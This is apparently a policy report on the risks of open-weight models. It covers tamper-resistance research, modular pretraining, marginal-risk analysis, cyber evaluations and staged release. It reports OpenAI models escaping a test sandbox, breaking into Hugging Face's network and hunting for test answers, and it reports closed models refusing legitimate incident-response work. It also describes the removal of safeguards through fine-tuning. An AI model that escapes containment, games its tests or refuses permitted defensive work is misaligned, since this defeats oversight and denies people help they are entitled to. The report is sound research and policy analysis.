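Another approach is to make a model resistant to tampering after it has learned the dangerous material. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented an influential early method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

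The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses knowledge of a subject. A program then simulates an attacker by copying the model and training the copy for several steps to recover what the safeguard suppressed. It measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this many times with different simulated attackers, while checking that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

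In mathematical terms, the developer looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible, averaged over the simulated attacks:

λ<sub>TR</sub> × L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ)) + λ<sub>retain</sub> × L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. L<sub>TR</sub> is high when the attack succeeds, and L<sub>retain</sub> is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The developer chooses the two λ values to set how much each term counts.

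Suppose one version of a model has an L<sub>TR</sub> of 0.9 and an L<sub>retain</sub> of 0.1, so it is useful but easy to attack. Another has 0.3 and 0.5, so it is harder to attack but less capable. If both λ values are 1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second version is better because its total is lower. If the developer raises λ<sub>retain</sub> to 4, the totals become 1.3 and 2.3, and the first version is better. Other defences involve the same trade-off. Casper and colleagues report that methods which withstand a lot of further training tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

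The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, the errors were large for the first few steps of the attack and then quickly shrank. Rewarding the model for remaining uncertain about the dangerous subject worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of further training. A later version of their work claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. They assumed the attacker would use only further training and spend far less than the model originally cost to train. Anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards, so the durability ratio would already be above 1.

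Qi and colleagues then retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, on the models their inventors had released, using only the kinds of attack that the inventors said the defences could withstand. Small changes to the test made both defences fail. The original test of RepNoise had no random variation between runs. When Qi and colleagues repeated it with ordinary random variation, some of the attacks succeeded. They concluded that a defence can easily look more durable than it is, because its inventors can test only a few of the attacks that other people might try.

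Casper and colleagues describe the same gap across the field. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps, but when others test these defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

Results were no better in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with added defences, one of them TAR. It used nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each. It then gave the altered models' answers to harmful requests a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. To exclude attacks that wrecked the model, it counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general test by 10% or less. For every model, with or without an added defence, at least one of these attacks raised the harmfulness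 score above 0.74.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models kept refusing, not whether they lacked dangerous knowledge, so their results don't count against filtering. The results do suggest that developers still can't rely on training a finished model to resist tampering. Tse and colleagues explain that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it rather than remove it. In one case, training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

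### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate part

Filtering also withholds knowledge from customers the developer trusts. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a second model for the laboratory could double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get several versions of a model from a single training run. Amodei mentioned this work, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in Anthropic's response to the July letter.

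Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small removable parts to a model, one for each sensitive subject. In each layer with such parts, the output is

h<sub>out</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + … + m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

E<sub>1</sub> is the large core, which handles general knowledge, and the other E terms are the small modules. Each m is a switch, set to 1 for on and 0 for off. The core's switch is always on.

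Training adjusts different parts of the model depending on the text. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the core and the virology module. The training program always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on ordinary text, the program adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

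Most of the virology knowledge should then end up in the virology module. The developer deletes that module before publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could turn a disabled module back on. A hosted service could keep the module and turn it on only for approved laboratories. With four modules, one training run can produce 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of the model, each with a different combination of modules.

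The main experiment used an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Roland and colleagues compared it with five separately filtered models. GRAM gave similar results using about a fifth of the computing. They also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, both GRAM and filtering left them further behind on the removed subjects but hardly affected other subjects.

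Removing a module didn't remove all of the model's knowledge of its subject. In a small test with children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that a model without the module for one type of story performed like an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A filtered model did about the same, at 65%. Much of what a model needs to predict specialised text is ordinary language, which it learns anyway.

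GRAM did much better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half of the training data labelled, the filtered models reached 85% on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 60% for GRAM. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs similar unlabelled text. This could be a major advantage, because no filter will find every dangerous document in trillions of words.

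The evidence on durability is thin. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with roughly half a million tokens of further training, about 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

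The largest model had 5 billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, hasn't used GRAM in any production model, and isn't sure that it ever will. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested a related technique on models with up to 32 billion weights, but attached the removable parts after pre-training. That may help remove behaviour learned later, though it can't remove knowledge already in the rest of the model.

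### What these methods can't keep out

A user can give a model information that it never learned, for example in a document or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the filtered models did well when they could read a scientific summary containing each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this in an unaltered model, so the two methods work better together than separately. But every combination the researchers tried failed when the attacker could also train the model further.

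How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. A filtered model might still explain the document, connect it with others or correct the user's mistakes. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

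Some dangerous skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. Finding flaws in software to fix them takes much the same skill as finding them to exploit them. Removing everything that teaches a model to find flaws would probably make it a worse programmer, while removing only explicit hacking guides might leave most of the skill intact. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for filtering, and Roland and colleagues concede that a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

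GRAM's cybersecurity results are inconclusive. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, and the tests measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into a computer. The core also learned from a large collection of ordinary code. These methods are therefore most promising for biology, where the dangerous facts are more specialised, and weakest for cyberattacks, the main concern in the tests of GLM-5.3.

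Filtering and GRAM also have to start before the model is trained. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can't go back and filter the data, and training a leading model again could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a developer who plans ahead may not find out that the filter was too weak until the end of a long training run. Of the three approaches, only training against tampering can be applied to a finished model, and it has the worst record.

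### What developers can share

Developers can share filters easily. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models, so another developer can start with a working example. But each developer trains on different data and has to run the filter on all of it. The run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost $5,760 at $2 per chip-hour. If the classifier needed the same 0.83% of computing in a $100 million training run, it would add about $830,000, which a company that can pay for the rest could afford.

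Adapting the filter may take more work than running it. A list of English biology terms will miss documents in Chinese or Russian, and a biology filter is no use for nuclear physics. The developer also has to decide how much harmless science to give up. GRAM takes even more work to adopt, because each developer has to build the modules into the model and direct the training data to them from the start.

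Knowledge about which filters work would be especially valuable to share because it is expensive to produce. Testing a filter properly means training one model with it and another without it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford such research. She said the big companies can, but they keep their training methods secret because of competition and worries about copyright. O'Brien also reported in 2025 having seen little from open-model developers about data filtering. If OpenAI explained how it had filtered the data for gpt-oss, other developers might avoid the same disappointing results.

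Developers can't be equally open with the dangerous documents. A collection of everything a filter has caught would help others build a better filter, but also help someone put the removed knowledge back into a model. O'Brien and colleagues held back their dataset of filtered text for safety reasons. Developers could share such collections with approved researchers and publish only the general categories.

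Tests of durability are easier to publish, and they work best when outsiders run them, because inventors can easily overestimate their own defences, as Qi and colleagues showed. *TamperBench* is open source, so anyone can run the same set of attacks on a new model. Because those attacks are already known, publishing them probably helps attackers less than it helps developers, who might otherwise release a model with a safeguard that doesn't work.

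Shared filters also protect people better when every developer of comparable models uses them. In the table of costs, a single rival without a durable safeguard brought the price of the capability back down to $4,400. Free filtering software makes it cheaper for that rival to filter its data but doesn't give it a reason to. The rival would lose some training data and perhaps some of its model's skill in biology, while most of the benefit would go to the public. And even if every developer filtered its next model, people could still download the unfiltered models already public.

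## Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

An altered copy of an open model adds to the danger only if it helps someone do harm they couldn't have done anyway. Defenders can download the same model, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it does depends on what each side could already do, what the model adds, and how quickly defenders use it.

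### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowed a method from computer security to assess it. For each kind of misuse, they ask six questions:

1. What is the threat, who would carry it out, and with what resources?
2. How much of this risk exists already, without open models?
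3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence shows that open models add to the risk, given those defences?
5. How easily could defenders deal with the addition?
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on what open access is compared with. A model that describes a pathogen adds little if Wikipedia has the same description. An analyst who instead compares publishing a model with selling access to it has to account for how often people get past the hosted version's safeguards.

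Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these questions and found six incomplete. On their own, those six didn't show that open models had made misuse worse, though their conclusions could still be correct.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search automatically for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could run them too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models can run on a phone or laptop, people with no special skill can use the adapted versions, and there were already many victims.

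The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, spend money on using them, and not lose ground as models improved.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the risk of a release against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small additions build up

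Comparing each release only with what is already available can miss the cumulative risk, because every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each release raises the risk of some harm by 2%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by about 22%, since 1.02<sup>10</sup> is about 1.22. After fifty such releases, the risk would be about 2.7 times the original.

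Once one of two equally capable models is public, publishing the other adds almost nothing, so its developer can claim a marginal risk close to zero. If each developer expects the other to publish, both can make that claim before either model is released.

One remedy is to compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with current alternatives. The tenth developer in the example would then have to report the full 22%, which would show the total effect of many small increases. This comparison doesn't settle how much of the increase that developer is responsible for, and it becomes less useful as defences change.

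### How far open models trail in cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on two kinds of test.

One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

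The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network result because it had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks to test models on. The network result is also hard to interpret, because a model that stops at step 11 may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long job.

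The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. The figures for narrow tasks include only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model and closed comparison | One full network run | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

For the price of one Opus run, a person could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro. The extra runs are a big advantage on tasks where success depends partly on chance, but a small one if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

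V4-Pro's safeguards barely slowed the testers. The model occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 helped with security work that sounded professional.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The result applies only to cyber ability. It also can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

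Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, soon improved on earlier open models. CAISI (2026) tested it jointly with AISI in July, before Moonshot had published the weights. On the same 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had managed six and seven, and its safeguards didn't prevent these attempts. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

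In another test, each model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

The agencies switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer can't count on getting 28.5 steps out of a closed model. Anyone with the hardware, however, can now get the 17 steps out of K3. Marginal risk depends more on the difference in how much help an attacker can get from each model than on the difference in the models' abilities.

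One success in ten could also be enough for a patient attacker. If that were K3's true success rate, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network had a planted route in, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders might notice the first failed attempt and block later ones.

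### The lag as preparation time

AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before comparable ability becomes available without the same safeguards. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the government was using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

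AISI's latest test indicates that defenders should prepare for AI models that can break into well-protected networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated network in every run they completed, although its designers had planted no route in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

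AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models a better starting position than it intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

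AISI announced this on 1 December 2026. If open models followed four to seven months later, as they did before, they would reach the same level between April and July 2027. That lag may not hold after such a large advance.

How much those months help defenders depends on how quickly each one acts. In a hypothetical example, a software maker uses a closed model to find and repair a set of flaws, finishing 60 days after the model's release. Its customers then have to install the repairs. The table shows how long each customer stays exposed after an equally capable open model appears, with months counted as 30 days.

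| Customer | Time to install | Exposed, 7-month lag | Exposed, 4-month lag | Exposed, no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | 5 days | 0 days | 0 days | 65 days |
| Ordinary company | 90 days | 0 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| Hospital with old equipment | 365 days | 215 days | 305 days | 425 days |

When the lag shrinks from seven months to four, the ordinary company loses its protection, while the online service stays safe and the hospital remains exposed. The hospital would gain more from following Haigh's advice to take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly. He also told organisations to deal with flaws in connected systems within hours rather than days.

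The last column shows what would happen if a developer published the weights of the most capable model on the day it was ready. Attackers and defenders would get access at the same time, and even the online service would be exposed for two months. Defenders have time to prepare only because the leading models are closed, so evidence that defenders can cope with open models several months behind the frontier only weakly supports publishing a model at the frontier.

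The table also assumes that defenders can use the closed model and attackers can't. In July 2026, Hugging Face found that defenders can't always rely on having access to a closed model.

### The defender that closed models refused

Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models, discovered that month that an AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's access credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the investigation. An alarm system that uses language models to sort warnings had detected the intrusion, but staff still had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

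The investigators first gave the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests; they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

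The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also meant that staff did not send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

The Hugging Face case is a clear example of an open model helping a defender when closed models refused. Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and it has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them. But the refusals are specific events that the providers could have disputed, and staff had tried the closed models first.

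The open model helped with the investigation after other tools had raised the alarm, so the incident is weaker evidence about preventing attacks than about investigating them. GLM-5.2 was also useful to Hugging Face partly because its safeguards let it handle attack material, which makes it useful to attackers too. A closed provider could offer defenders much of the same benefit by checking who its customers are and loosening its filters for security teams. It would have to do so in advance, since a company can't wait for approval during a break-in. Hugging Face similarly advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

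When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had happened during one of its model evaluations. The models involved were closed OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. According to Forlini, they had escaped a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. So closed weights didn't prevent this attack, and an open model helped clean up after it. But OpenAI could deactivate the prototype and restrict access to its weights afterwards, which no developer can do once a model's weights are published.

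### More attacks on old weaknesses

The best evidence on the attackers' side came four months later in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, which reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers used agent software that security testers had built to probe their own defences. They ran it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

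The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and said the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The agents looked for things like leaked passwords and badly configured services. They were faster and cheaper than people, searched more thoroughly, and learned from their failures. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, at least for now. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

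AI agents can help attackers do far more harm even without giving them new abilities. Suppose 1% of organisations have left a login unprotected. A criminal group that checks 200 organisations a month by hand will find two of them. If AI agents let it check 20,000, it will find 200. Even if half of the vulnerable organisations fixed the problem, the group would still find 100, which is 50 times as many as before.

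There is now much better evidence than in 2024 that open models add to the risk of cyberattacks, the fourth of Kapoor and colleagues' questions. How much they add is uncertain because the NCSC grouped open models with illegal resellers. Without open models, some of these attackers would have bought stolen access to closed ones. They would probably have paid more, and the models' developers could have cut off their access.

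States also benefit from open models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. These well-resourced groups might have managed without open models, so they mostly save time and money.

The attacks also bear on the assumption that defenders would invest. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. Underspending on protection mattered less when attackers had to search for weaknesses by hand. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI in general to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to work alone. But the agency thinks they will eventually become the best answer, according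 to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

Keeping the strongest models closed won't protect a company that leaves a password exposed for years. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that having hosted models report suspicious users would also offer limited protection, perhaps for "a few months at best", because people can run open models themselves. That is close to the lag that AISI measured. A delay of a few months helps only organisations that use it to make repairs.

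### A patch and a vaccine

Software has an advantage over many other targets because a patch can reach millions of machines almost as soon as somebody writes it. The most popular sites exposed to Heartbleed installed the patch within 48 hours. Many smaller sites took longer, though the patch was available to everyone.

That speed applies only to flaws defenders know about. RAND research cited by the defence think tank RUSI found that flaws attackers kept secret stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. AI might shorten that by helping defenders find the flaws sooner. But AI also helps attackers exploit published flaws, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns that organisations now have less time to patch a flaw after it becomes public.

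Defence against a pathogen is slower, and AI may not speed it up much. Amodei argued in Anthropic's response to the July letter that capable enough models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years of practical work even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

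The example favours defenders slightly more than he suggests. American regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But making and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer, and millions died in the meantime.

An AI model can speed up the thinking in such a project more easily than the trials, manufacturing and delivery. The figures in this table are invented. They assume that AI makes the thinking ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged.

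| | Work AI speeds up | Remaining work | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 11 days to find and repair it | 10 days to install the patch | 21 days | 11.1 days |
| New pathogen | 1 month to design a vaccine | 11 months of trials, production and delivery | 12 months | 11.1 months |

AI shortens the software response by 47% and the vaccine response by about 8%. Delay also does more harm with a pathogen. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every ten days reaches 400 cases after 20 days and, if nothing slows it, about 105 million after 200 days. Some malicious software also spreads by itself, but its victims can disconnect a machine and restore it from a backup.

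Supporters of openness dispute the biological argument. Kapoor and colleagues point out that accurate information about dangerous pathogens is already on the internet. They cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding information for a biological attack. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, and that defences may be stronger at the later stage when someone tries to turn knowledge into a weapon. Attackers also have to do physical work, so the remaining work listed in the table slows both sides.

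These replies were strong in early 2024, but the studies tested models far weaker than today's. An attacker gains little from a model that only repeats an encyclopedia, but one that can diagnose why an experiment failed might replace some of the practical experience the attacker lacks. Amodei offers no measurement showing that any model, open or closed, can take someone through the whole process, and he presents the danger as a worry about sufficiently capable models.

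He wants rigorous pre-release testing to settle the matter. A useful test would have to compare people with and without the model on harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, because exam questions about biology don't show whether someone can do the work. Mistakenly withholding a harmless model for six months would delay some useful research, but mistakenly publishing a dangerous one could leave the world exposed until a countermeasure is ready.

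### Who needs the model for defence

Cybersecurity also has far more defenders than biosecurity. Everyone who runs a website, a hospital network or a piece of shared software must defend it against hackers. A company that withholds its model's weights can't easily vet all these defenders, and many can't afford its prices, so some are left worse off. In biosecurity, a company could identify most of the laboratories that design vaccines or track outbreaks and give them access to a hosted model, without releasing weights that contain knowledge of dangerous viruses.

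The case for open weights is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, even though attackers already use open models for hacking. The cybersecurity case depends largely on defenders doing routine work that many have put off, whereas defenders in biology could be months too late even if they acted immediately.

Fake sexual images don't fit either pattern. The victims have nothing to patch, and an open model does little to help them defend themselves. Platforms can remove the images, and hosting sites can take down models made to produce them. But Kapoor and colleagues think it generally isn't feasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, which are already on people's own devices.

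## Deciding how much to release, and when

A developer has options between keeping a model on its own servers and publishing the weights. In a staged release, it widens access gradually and decides at each stage whether to go further. Özcan and colleagues want such decisions to depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release, not on ideology or precedent.

### Steps between closed and open

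Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several steps. The company publishes open-weight models and sells a service that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers.

The developer can start by giving access to a few vetted defenders. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving trusted organisations time to prepare their defences before the public had access. Filters and account checks work at this step, though the developer may loosen some so that defenders can handle attack material. The developer can also let vetted safety researchers examine the weights and the model's internal activity. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

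With monitored public access, anyone can use the model through a chat page or API. Outsiders can test its answers and build products on it, but they can't examine its internal workings. The developer keeps all the controls of a hosted model and can see how people try to misuse it.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. This gives them many of the benefits of an open model, including the ability to build safety tools. But it carries more risk than ordinary API access, because customers can train away refusals. The provider then depends on monitoring and on its ability to cut customers off.

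A controlled download gives approved users their own copy of the model, which they can inspect and alter freely. The developer chooses the recipients and can bind them by contract, but it can't see what they do. A single leak would make it an open release. If 200 organisations each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%. With 20 organisations it would be about 10%. Controlled download therefore suits a small group of researchers much better than a large customer base.

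| Arrangement | Safeguards that still work | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal | Chosen defenders can use the model; chosen researchers may study its internals |
| Monitored public access | The same, applied to many more people | Anyone can test answers and build products |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Monitoring, bans and withdrawal; refusals may weaken | Customers can adapt the model but can't take it away |
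| Controlled download | Choice of recipients, contracts, and safeguards in the weights | Approved users can inspect, run and alter the model |
| Full release | Only safeguards in the weights, until someone removes them | Anyone can inspect, run and alter the model |

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals. Testing the finished product doesn't measure this. In worst-case testing, the developer removes the model's safeguards, tries to make it perform as dangerously as possible, and compares the result with what people can already obtain.

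OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. It had already postponed the release twice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the second delay by saying, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

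They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its Preparedness Framework's level for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
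|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
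| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

On the test with long answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version, with its safeguards removed, beat the human expert score of about 20%. Anyone who tested only the released model would have learned almost nothing about its biological knowledge. However, even the worst-case version was worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

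SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the worst-case model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological ability available in open models but didn't substantially advance it. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

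The researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, not to the other open models they compared it with. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, so the conclusion that it added little danger is fairly well supported. But it also means that nobody measured how dangerous the other models could become. OpenAI also had a more worrying model than o3, ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology.

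Thinking Machines reported similar work on two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its staff tested them for dangerous knowledge, for willingness to help with ordinary misuse, and for harmful answers to text, images and sound in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested them before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

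Thinking Machines also made versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests. On weapons and cyber tasks, these remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its summary gives no scores and doesn't name the comparison models, so readers can't tell from it how close the results were.

OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss went beyond other open models and whether it reached a fixed level of danger. Thinking Machines did not apply the second test to Inkling and relied mainly on the first, which measures marginal risk. A dangerous model can pass that test if equally dangerous ones are already public. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

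### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. It uses "red lines", which are outcomes a developer must not allow, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions stripped of their safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
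| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

A model can move into the red zone after its weights are public, perhaps because someone finds a new way to use it. The response then has to come from others, such as hosting sites and the people defending likely targets.

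Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer can't control where people run it, more people can alter it, and its danger depends on the most a skilled person could get out of it. They weigh these reasons against society's resilience, such as how quickly organisations patch software and whether DNA suppliers check their orders.

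Suppose 1,000 people would use a certain ability to do harm, and a hosted service stops 95% of them, leaving 50. If the same model is public and people remove its safeguards, all 1,000 can use it to do harm. A society that could cope with 100 such people could accept the hosted model but not the open one. The model would be safe to publish only if it were weak enough to help no more than 100 of them.

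The framework contains no such numbers. It relies on an overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones, and the one keener to publish will be tempted to choose green. The threshold can also rise if defences improve, so a model held back one year might be safe to publish the next.

### GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's new policy

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people would use its abilities for harm. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

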